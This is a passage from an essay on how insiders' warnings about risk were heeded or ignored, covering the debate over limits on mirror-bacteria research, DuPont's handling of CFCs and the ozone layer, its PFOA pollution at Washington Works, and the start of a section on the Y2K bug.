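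That comparison is weaker than it looks. Biologists halted some cloning experiments in 1974, but a company made human insulin four years later. The 38 authors also asked for no new restrictions on most of the research Zhu describes. His fear is more reasonable about intermediate steps, which the authors wanted to limit and others want to limit further.

Zhu does not defend making mirror bacteria. He calls a prohibition on creating dangerous organisms uncontroversial and is one of more than a dozen investigators voluntarily drawing up ethical limits. But he thinks specific rules should wait until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, which nobody has done. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he thinks regulators would still have time.

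Other critics doubt the danger itself. According to the American Association of Immunologists (2025), David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article gave an inflated view of the risk, though he found the technical report more reasoned. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. Zhu points to glycans, the complex carbohydrates found on cells, which vary more in handedness than proteins do and might help the immune system recognize a mirror bacterium.

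Researchers can partly test these objections. Fady's centre offers grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, none of which require a mirror organism. The centre's computer simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, which counts against Perrin, but Ireland judges the evidence on immune evasion less certain. Esvelt maintains that nobody has seriously challenged the main hypothesis. The decisive experiment would be to make the organism and expose animals to it, which the authors want to prevent, so some uncertainty will remain however many molecules researchers test.

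### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone agrees that chemists may make single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce or evolve, and that no one should make a living mirror bacterium. People disagree about what lies between the two, above all the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drug research far faster than chemists can.

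Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, because she thinks it would bring a mirror cell too close. Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and says it is still years away. He expects it to speed up drug discovery drastically and sees a wide gap between it and a living organism. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, but he also suggested at the National Academies workshop that the ribosome might be a red line.

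The 2024 article proposed stopping at a complete genome or set of proteins, so a limit at the ribosome would be stricter. It would also take away a tool that drug researchers want, whereas the current halt requires almost no sacrifice.

Another option is to limit the size of mirror molecules. One of the 38 authors suggests in Scientific American's *Deadly 'reverse' cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* that scientists might work freely with small mirror molecules while governments forbid stockpiles of longer ones. Companies that make DNA to order could likewise be allowed to sell a few mirror genes but nothing approaching a genome. A size limit is easier to check than a researcher's intentions, though someone would still have to set it.

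Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he has reason to want a wide range of research to stay permitted. He still argues for a safety margin, because if the line were drawn just short of mirror bacteria, crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. He also worries about delay, because ordinary research is already eroding some of the possible lines before anyone has decided whether they matter. Supporters of a stricter limit looked to a summit in Singapore scheduled for September 2026. Founders Pledge, in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, called it the leading near-term chance to build agreement on prohibiting the mirror ribosome.

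## Refrigerants and the ozone layer: DuPont and CFCs

Unlike mirror bacteria, CFCs were in wide commercial use by the mid-1970s. They cooled refrigerators and cars, propelled hairspray, and were used to make foam insulation and clean electronic circuits. Chemists at General Motors had identified them as refrigerants in 1928, and their main appeal was that they were nonflammable and had low toxicity. DuPont sold them as Freon and owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

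DuPont's promise in March 1988 to stop making them followed its own scientists' advice, but by then it also had commercial reasons to stop.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that react with almost nothing at ground level. That made them safe in a kitchen, but it also means that nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift about for years until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom loose. Two reactions follow:

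Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom in the stratosphere. The two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, meaning that it drives the reactions but comes out unchanged, so one atom can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

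Even modest CFC emissions can therefore do great damage to the ozone layer. Because CFCs survive for decades, each year's emissions add to what is still in the atmosphere, so chlorine levels can keep rising even when emissions are steady.

### A warning from outside the industry

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed this mechanism in *Nature* in 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland, both outsiders to the industry, worked out where the CFCs would go.

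With help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland held a press conference. They said that losing even a tenth of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays. Both worked outside the industry, so CFC makers could not fire them. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the companies bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and how a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

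In 1972 DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what became of the roughly one billion pounds of fluorocarbons that escaped into the air each year. It wrote in the invitation that it was "prudent that we investigate any effects" on plants and animals. Nineteen companies set up a joint research programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million. None of them had considered ozone before two university chemists did.

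### The 1975 pledge and the fight against regulation

In 1975 DuPont responded to Molina and Rowland by promising to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It set no threshold and named no outside judge, so DuPont itself would decide when research was credible and a threat significant. Meanwhile it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for more science, and warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

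Some shoppers boycotted CFC sprays, and in June 1975 the consumer-goods company SC Johnson announced that it would drop CFCs from its products. Gillette and others followed. They could switch easily because hydrocarbon propellants were already available and cheaper. DuPont's scientists played no part in this change, which nearly every American company had made by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays.

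According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the shift put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk and left American producers with idle plants. After inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. European makers kept supplying their own aerosol companies, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont had learned that rules that applied only in the United States would hurt it and help its rivals.

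In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed regulating the remaining uses and eventually banning the chemicals. Although this forecast from the country's leading scientific body may have met the terms of the 1975 pledge, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of CFC makers and users.

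For a while the science moved in DuPont's favour. A 1981 industry assessment, held in the archives of the UN's environment agency, UNEP, reports that DuPont and two university groups each checked ozone measurements for the 1970s and found no significant loss. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration was reluctant to introduce new rules, and public interest faded.

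DuPont then stopped paying for research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but Richard Heckert, later the chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In a 1986 statement, the company said that some had met its environmental criteria in 1980 and would have suited certain uses, but that neither the market nor the government had given anyone a reason to switch. By either account, the substitutes would stay in the laboratory until a law made CFCs scarce.

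### The ozone hole and the NRDC lawsuit

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring since at least 1981. Scientists had expected a slow decline over many decades, and no model had predicted a hole. For two years they argued over whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible. They later established that the polar vortex, the winter winds circling Antarctica, traps air cold enough to form clouds in the stratosphere. Chemical reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns.

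A lawsuit was also putting pressure on the industry, as NRDC lawyer David Doniger recounts in NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. In 1980 the EPA had formally found that CFCs from uses such as refrigeration endangered the public, which legally required it to act. Under Reagan it did nothing, so NRDC sued. In the settlement, according to Doniger, the EPA agreed to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986. The administration now had to consider a repeat of the aerosol episode, with restrictions on American companies but not foreign ones, a problem that a treaty would avoid.

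Doniger has an interest in crediting his own lawsuit, but people in the industry were drawing the same conclusion. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Kevin Fay, who ran the Alliance, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted first.

### 1986: two insiders recommend a cap

The two insiders in this case were Steed, a chemical physicist, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist whom DuPont had hired in the early 1980s. In June 1986 they began a systematic review of the science.

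Steed and McFarland had the industry's own figures on CFC production, which showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. They put continued growth into models like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, and almost every scenario ended in a significant loss of ozone. They advised holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

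This was a small request compared with what others wanted. The EPA said chlorine would keep accumulating unless production immediately fell by 85%, and environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within a decade. Like the signatories of the Berg letter, the two scientists asked for something the people in charge could accept.

DuPont announced the new position in September 1986, after the Alliance had done so. It still believed that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard", and it expected to wait many more years for an adequate understanding of the atmosphere. But because nobody could say what rate of growth was safe, it now treated uncertainty as a reason to limit emissions rather than to put off regulation, as it had before. Its managers had learned something new from the models and the figures, but they had also changed their minds about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

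DuPont called for an international agreement and said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if someone provided the incentives. European producers suspected that it had secretly made a breakthrough. Steed tried to win over the other manufacturers, and the Europeans reluctantly accepted a limit, as long as it left room for some growth.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels, then required countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries more time. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont had wanted 20 or 30 years for the transition and thought the science justified a limit but not an immediate cut. It still backed the treaty because it preferred the treaty to stricter American rules.

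Doniger credits NRDC with breaking the last resistance to a treaty. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, had proposed "personal protection" instead, and NRDC told reporters that this meant hats and sunglasses. The ridicule may well have mattered in Washington, but DuPont had endorsed a treaty the year before.

### March 1988: from a cap to a phase-out

In the autumn of 1987, scientists flew instruments through the ozone hole and found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. Scientists at a conference that November confirmed the link between CFCs and the hole, but DuPont did not change its position.

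*Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology hosted by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, lists the events that followed. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. In early March Heckert, by then chairman, refused. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists reviewing the measurements, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Models had predicted that such losses would come much later. On 24 March, three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

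McFarland was the only member of the panel from industry. He presumably knew roughly what it would report while Heckert was turning the senators down, but he and Steed went to the director of the Freon division only once the findings were public. They told him that restoring the stratosphere would require ending nearly all CFC production. They gave up the cap they had supported in 1986 because the new measurements had just shown that the models behind it were too optimistic. Senior managers accepted their advice within a week.

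DuPont kept its plants open. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, the division's director, committed the company to an "orderly transition" that would end by the turn of the century. The commercial risk was considerable. *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the worldwide market at $2.7 billion a year and reported that the main replacement refrigerant, 134a, was at least five years from sale. Steed warned that success was not guaranteed. A promising replacement for a CFC solvent had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, and if 134a failed too, a competitor might bring a replacement to market first.

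### Evidence, profit or a network of scientists

Scholars and the company itself have offered different reasons for these decisions. The table sets DuPont's conduct beside what was changing around it.

| Period | Scientific evidence | Regulation and business | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–83 | Forecasts of ozone loss fall from 16% to 2–4% | Threat of new rules fades; substitutes cost too much to sell | Lobbied against rules; stopped funding research on substitutes |
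| 1986 | Unexplained Antarctic hole; models show harm from continued growth | NRDC settlement makes American rules likely | Backed a worldwide cap |
| Autumn 1987 | Aircraft find chlorine monoxide in the hole | Montreal Protocol signed | Kept its position |
| March 1988 | Panel reports losses over the Northern Hemisphere | Tighter treaty expected | Promised to end production |

DuPont said it followed the science. Heckert later said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". The events of the last three weeks fit this account well. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol in the same month, but DuPont had supported the treaty for some time, and the panel's report was the only real surprise. If the company had simply been looking for a good moment to announce a profitable exit, it could have taken the one the senators offered, but Heckert turned it down.

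Hard evidence explains DuPont's conduct in the preceding months less well. By November 1987 scientists had firm evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica, but DuPont hesitated. It could reply that the hole formed in unusual conditions far from any city, whereas the panel had measured losses above populated areas. That distinction is reasonable, but the 1975 pledge included no such condition. Hard evidence also cannot explain the 1986 decision, because by DuPont's own account there was none at the time.

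Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's behavior by its commercial interests. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont projected that the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies had the chemical expertise to make them. Andersen and colleagues report that an EPA team of experts estimated the new chemicals would cost only 3 to 5 times as much as CFCs to produce. If both figures were about right, the profit margins would have been large. Customers had little reason to object, because the refrigerant was a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator.

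Critics of DuPont make the same point more harshly. *Du Pont*, a campaigning case study, quotes Glas on the "tremendous market potential" of a business whose old products were about to be removed by regulation. It also quotes Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, who said that companies welcomed the treaty because their CFC patents had run out. DuPont officials denied that patents influenced them.

Profit explains the 1986 decision better than the evidence does, and it explains why DuPont insisted on a worldwide rule. But DuPont had known about the substitutes and their high prices since about 1980, and had shelved them. They became attractive only when a law seemed likely to force customers to buy them, so the commercial motive depended on the ozone hole, the lawsuit and the diplomacy that followed. Profit also does little to explain why DuPont made its promise in the fourth week of March rather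 than the first.

The political scientist Peter Haas interviewed more than 35 people involved in the negotiations. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he credits what he calls an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who shared an understanding of the problem and pressed governments and manufacturers to act on it. He thinks their most important achievement was influencing the US government and DuPont, because that changed the circumstances in which everyone else had to decide.

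McFarland is good evidence for this. He belonged to both the network and the company, so the panel's findings reached DuPont through someone who had helped to produce them, and managers could hardly dismiss them as activism. He also co-wrote a 2007 study that helped persuade governments to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of CFC substitutes that also harm ozone. Yet most of the network was already in place in 1980, when DuPont was organising against the EPA. Haas's theory explains how the company came to believe the evidence, but the other two theories are needed to explain why that belief led to action.

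A comparison with DuPont's British competitor, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), suggests how much the threat of American rules mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe think the two companies had much the same long-term interest in selling substitutes, and both had access to the same published research. But ICI faced no lawsuit and no EPA deadline at home. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom later helped run the phase-out, describe ICI as obstructive and slow to accept the science even after the treaty. The comparison is imperfect, because ICI may also have lacked an insider like McFarland.

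Maxwell and Briscoe also give some credit to DuPont's habit of working with regulators instead of simply fighting them, which Irving Shapiro had encouraged after becoming chairman in 1974. The habit can't have been enough by itself, because it was well established in 1984, when DuPont decided to keep using PFOA.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. The prospect of American rules made managers willing to accept a cap, and the chance to sell substitutes made it easy to accept. Steed and McFarland gave them a scientific case for the cap, and in 1988 used new measurements to get a decision within days.

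Without its insiders' warnings, DuPont would perhaps not have acted much later than it did. An ICI executive remarked in 1988 that CFCs were obviously going to disappear in the end, and the EPA called for a total ban that September. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs urged his colleagues to announce a phase-out first because he thought other producers would otherwise do so and take the credit. His concern for the company's reputation qualifies its claim that nobody discussed money that week. But a year's head start by the largest producer mattered a good deal, because it showed customers and governments that replacements were coming.

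### Phase-out and recovery

In June 1990, governments meeting in London tightened the Montreal Protocol to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In 1991, DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable, citing new measurements from the Arctic, and President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. On the four-step scale, DuPont acknowledged the risk and committed to a limit in 1986, and governments agreed on a binding rule in 1987. The industry changed its conduct mostly after that, as substitutes reached the market.

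DuPont earned less from the change than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers replaced its cleaning solvent with water-based methods or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and limited HCFCs, with which the company had planned to meet up to 40% of former CFC demand. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Only about 15% of the old uses had moved to another fluorinated chemical. For the rest, people had found different technologies, sealed leaks or done without.

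Atmospheric scientists can measure the results of limiting CFCs every spring, whereas the biologists at Asilomar never learned whether their precautions had prevented anything. WMO (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was one of the smallest in recent decades. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010.

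The next hole was much bigger. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, ranked it the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles in the peak season. The cause was an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

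Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). But factories still use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, and some of these chemicals leak. Research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

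## A toxic chemical in Teflon production: DuPont and PFOA

Two years before it backed a worldwide cap on CFCs, DuPont had to decide what to do about perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA, a soap-like compound that steadies the reaction that makes Teflon. Starting in 1951, the company bought PFOA from 3M and used it at its Washington Works plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia. The plant discharged PFOA into the river, emitted it from smokestacks and buried it in landfills. By 2003 it had released more than 1.7 million pounds.

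PFOA contains very stable bonds between carbon and fluorine. It resists heat and repels water, but it doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont's staff, who called it C-8, knew about both problems by the end of the 1970s.

### What the company's doctors found

Shapira and Zingales trace the early findings through company files. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1970, DuPont scientists classed the chemical as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1978, a company physician noted raised liver enzymes in the plant's workers, and a year later the company's laboratory reported eye ulcers in rats and deaths among dogs.

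On 20 March 1981, 3M told DuPont that rats fed PFOA during pregnancy had fetuses with damaged eyes. Bruce Karrh, DuPont's medical director, thought the study was probably valid and passed the news to his superiors within five days (Karrh 1981, *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (FC-143)*). Two DuPont specialists visited 3M and agreed with him (DuPont 1981). On 1 April the plant moved all its female employees out of the Teflon area. DuPont's *Time Line for C-8 Control Program* (1981) lists further steps in the following months, including blood tests, calls to local obstetricians and letters to air and water authorities.

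Staff also looked at the children of women who had worked with the chemical. They found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies they were following had defects of the eye or nostril, one of them unconfirmed. A press account of Karrh's later testimony, reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen, gives the count as two in eight. A company epidemiologist, Bill Fayerweather, estimated the normal rate at about two in 1,000 and proposed a full study. At that rate, about one in 9,000 groups of eight births would have two or more cases by chance, although a cluster someone has already noticed is not a random sample. By July the study was on hold. Karrh testified that another company doctor had looked into the cases and satisfied him that work was not the cause.

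DuPont did not report the babies' results to the EPA. In March 1982 it told employees that the rat finding had been a false alarm. DuPont's *C-8 (FC-143) Employee Communication* (1982) attributes the finding to the way 3M had prepared the eye tissue and reports that new animal studies had found no birth defects. Women could go back to the Teflon area. DuPont's own scientists had therefore told the managers who met in 1984 that PFOA did not cause birth defects, which makes the managers' decision look less callous than the 1981 findings alone would suggest.

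In late 1982 the plant was considering a scrubber to wash PFOA out of the exhaust from its Teflon dryers. One manager argued that employees would benefit little because their exposure was already low. Karrh (1982), in *Scrubbing of Fine Powder Dryer Exhausts*, agreed that the available data showed no chronic harm at those levels. He still recommended that the plant take "available practical steps", because PFOA stayed in the blood for a long time and doctors knew little about the effects of long exposure. He added that there was "obviously great potential" for exposure among people living nearby.

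The request was modest, much like the one the company's ozone scientists would make in 1986, but it had no effect. When the risk was to its own employees, DuPont had taken women off the job within twelve days. The neighbours had no such protection and didn't know they were at risk.

### The May 1984 meeting

In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains. On 21 May the company learned that the samples contained PFOA. The contaminated water systems served Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, across the river in Ohio. The next day managers met at headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, to discuss what to do about the chemical.

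According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont could stop using PFOA, keep using it but cut emissions, or keep using it and do nothing. Schmid's *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984) lists the engineers' costs for cutting emissions. Burning the PFOA in the dryer exhaust would cost $1 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. A scrubber would cost $3.5 million, plus $2.5 million a year, and would need some development work. It might break even if the plant could reuse what the scrubber caught.

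The participants agreed that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. They thought corporate image and legal liability would decide the matter. They counted only the liability DuPont would add from then on, since it was already liable for the past 32 years. None of the options looked attractive to the business that made Teflon powder, and Schmid wrote that they put its long-term future at risk. He noted that the costs were small for DuPont as a whole.

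Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to demand "total elimination", because they had no incentive to ask for less. He expected the product managers to answer that the business could not afford it. Shapira and Zingales take the expected demand to mean that the two departments wanted DuPont to give up PFOA. But Schmid was only predicting their position, and he may have meant eliminating only emissions and exposure, which much of the meeting was about. He also predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate all its emissions, once somebody found a way that did not penalise the business.

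DuPont's *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems*, a set of slides from June 1984, still lists incineration as something to pursue, and names lawsuits and bad press as potential liabilities. Yet DuPont was already planning to expand the plant, which Schmid calculated would raise its airborne PFOA emissions from 16,000 to 25,200 pounds a year. Shapira and Zingales say production doubled, but one of their sources, the environmental campaign group EWG (2003), gives figures for pollution, which rose from an estimated 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999.

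Schmid's summary reads like the record of a meeting that put the question off, and it records no decision to pollute. The expansion then went ahead without the incinerator. People who raise concerns inside a company may have a decision postponed more often than they are flatly refused, and a postponement is harder to argue with.

### Whether it paid to pollute

Shapira and Zingales ask whether DuPont's shareholders gained from the decision. They first estimate the cost to everyone else, counting only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only six diseases that scientists later linked to PFOA. Their estimate includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year. Using medical costs and a value of $3.6 million for each life lost, in 1984 dollars, they put the total cost at $369 million.

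Preventing that harm would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm itself. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The paper discounts future costs at 5.6% a year after inflation, because a sum due later is worth less than the same sum now. At that rate, the present value of running the incinerator for ever is $1 million ÷ 0.056, or about $17.9 million. Adding the construction cost gives roughly the paper's figure of $18.8 million. Abandoning PFOA altogether would have put at risk profits worth about $1.1 billion in 1984 terms, so the sensible course for society was to keep making Teflon and burn the waste.

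A company looking only at its own money does a different sum. It will pollute if

B > π × (L + R)

where B is what it saves by polluting, π is the chance that someone finds out, L is the legal bill if they do, and R is the business it loses through a damaged reputation. The authors set R at zero and B at about $19 million. For L they take what DuPont really paid and discount it at 9.8%, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984. Working through the main payments one by one gives these values:

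| Payment | Amount | Worth in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement over drinking water, 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring, 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| EPA settlement, 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of 3,500 lawsuits, 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Dividing $19 million by roughly $100 million gives 19%. If managers thought the chance of being caught was lower than that, the incinerator was a bad investment.

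The paper also gives a simpler comparison, equating a $1 billion penalty in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. This implies a discount rate of about 7.2%, since 1.072 multiplied by itself 33 times is about 10. At the 9.8% rate in the paper's detailed calculation, $1 billion paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth only $46 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable if the chance of detection was below about 41%. The paper reaches $100 million only because DuPont paid two-fifths of the money in 2005.

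Other adjustments also raise the threshold. According to the press account of Karrh's testimony, the further commitment in the drinking-water settlement was up to $235 million, which DuPont would owe only if the health study found harm. Using that figure instead of $350 million raises the threshold to between 23% and 29%, depending on when the money fell due. The incinerator would also have treated only the dryer exhaust, not the PFOA that went into the river, and it could not have removed liability for the previous 32 years. A serious loss of reputation or later clean-up costs would lower the threshold.

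Shapira and Zingales give two reasons to think detection seemed unlikely in 1984. When the EPA offered chemical companies an amnesty in 1991 for risks they had failed to report, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. They also list four lucky breaks without which the case against DuPont might have failed, and note that four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6% of the time. This second point is weaker evidence than the amnesty because it gives the odds of only one route to exposure, and there were presumably others.

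None of this shows that anyone at DuPont made this calculation. The paper cannot confirm what odds the executives had in mind, and it finds no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm people. The files it used also have gaps. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to put in writing, and in 2003 a West Virginia judge found that DuPont had destroyed evidence relevant to a PFOA lawsuit. A simpler explanation, suggested by Schmid's summary, is that the Teflon powder business would have had to pay for an incinerator out of its own profits, though the cost would have been tiny for DuPont as a whole, and the doctors who wanted lower exposure had no say over that budget.

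### Why courts, regulators and reputation did not stop it

The threat of a lawsuit was weak because it was distant. People outside DuPont could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and the company worked to keep them from learning about PFOA. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 executives received numbered copies of a memo on PFOA and had to return them for shredding. Companies can also pay the few victims who find out to keep quiet, and most lawyers have little reason to refuse such offers.

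Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had lobbied over, chemicals already on the market were presumed safe. The EPA could act on one only if it had evidence of substantial risk, which in practice had to come from the manufacturer. DuPont used several different names for PFOA in its reports. The company also had no limit for public exposure when Smith (1987), in *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (C-8)*, asked colleagues for an acceptable level in community drinking water, three years after DuPont had found the chemical there. DuPont then adopted a guideline of one part per billion, which it raised to 150 after the high readings.

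Once the pollution became known, DuPont hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with the agency. In West Virginia, the official who signed the state's first agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy that the company hired to carry out the agreement.

Reputation should have mattered more to DuPont than to most firms, but it restrains a firm only if someone discovers the harm, spreads the news and is believed, and if customers, investors or employers then care enough to act. Local newspapers relied on DuPont's advertising, and people at church shunned the family who first sued. National reporters took an interest only when court cases gave them documents they could safely quote.

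By 2003, when the story reached the national press, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched for articles blaming any of the 29 for PFOA and found none. A 2010 obituary of Richard Heckert, who was vice chairman in 1984, praised him for ending DuPont's production of CFCs. Shapira and Zingales conclude from this that fear for one's reputation deters people when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but does little when harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. One company's case cannot establish a general rule, but they report that other researchers have since tested and supported their hypotheses about local newspapers.

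Scores of employees knew enough to have told the public. One DuPont insider later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family". The company was by far the biggest employer in the area, so anyone it dismissed would have struggled to find similar work nearby. Shapira and Zingales conclude that internal warnings work when a problem costs the firm money, as theft does, and tend to fail when the firm profits from it.

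### How the facts came out

According to Shapira and Zingales, the insider who reported concerns about PFOA to the regulator worked for 3M, and the report led 3M to announce in 2000 that it would phase the chemical out. DuPont then started making its own PFOA.

The cattle that had died belonged to the Tennants, a farming family, and had been drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Local regulators told the Tennants that they were looking after the animals badly. Through a family connection, the Tennants found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. He noticed one passing reference to an obscure chemical among tens of thousands of pages, and 3M's announcement helped him identify it. DuPont settled with the family in 2001 for an undisclosed sum.

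Bilott also sent what he had found to the EPA. EPA (2004) accused DuPont of two decades of reporting failures, starting with the 1981 blood tests on pregnant workers. At the daily rates the agency could seek, the penalty for a single failure lasting from June 1981 to March 2001 would have exceeded $180 million. EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would settle eight counts by paying a $10.25 million penalty, the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, and spending $6.25 million on environmental projects. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability" (ENR, *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA*).

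By then the neighbours had brought a class action over their drinking water. They could sue without proving that they were ill because West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people recover the cost of medical checks after exposure to a hazardous substance. They also had emails that DuPont's lawyer had not realised the company's servers kept. In them he complained that the company would rather "save some money" than do the right thing.

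The settlement set up an independent panel of scientists. Bilott's team used the cash award to offer $400 to anyone who would take a blood test and answer questions, and about 65,000 people took part. In 2012 the panel linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It did not link PFOA to birth defects, the concern raised in 1981. About 3,500 of the 70,000 people who drank the water had one of the six conditions. Juries in the first trials each awarded between $1.6 million and $12.5 million, and in February 2017 DuPont settled all the cases for $670.7 million.

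DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, three decades after Karrh asked for practical steps. On the four-step scale, DuPont had a written guideline for the community by 1991 but did not change its conduct towards its neighbours until the courts exposed it. The replacement, GenX, belongs to the same chemical family, and scientists have not settled its long-term effects. The EPA has since limited PFOA in drinking water to four parts per trillion, 250 times stricter than the guideline DuPont set for itself and then abandoned.

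## The year 2000 computer bug

Bob Bemer, an American programmer who helped create the business language COBOL, warned in print in 1971 and again in 1979 that computers would go wrong when the century changed. Almost nobody acted. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian who had once operated computers at IBM, published much the same warning, and by the end of the decade companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Both insiders were right about the fault, but people still argue about how much of the money was well spent.

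### The missing digits

Many programs recorded only the last two digits of a year. To work out the age of someone born in 1965, such a program subtracted 65 from the current year, so in 1999 it calculated 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 it would calculate 00 − 65 = −65. Some programs would then stop, and others would continue with the wrong answer. In 2000, payroll software at a Berlin opera house calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95, presumably by ignoring the minus sign, and denied the parents a family subsidy.

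That example comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a computer scientist who ran year 2000 consulting for the accountancy firm Deloitte. He has firsthand knowledge of the work and some reason to defend it.

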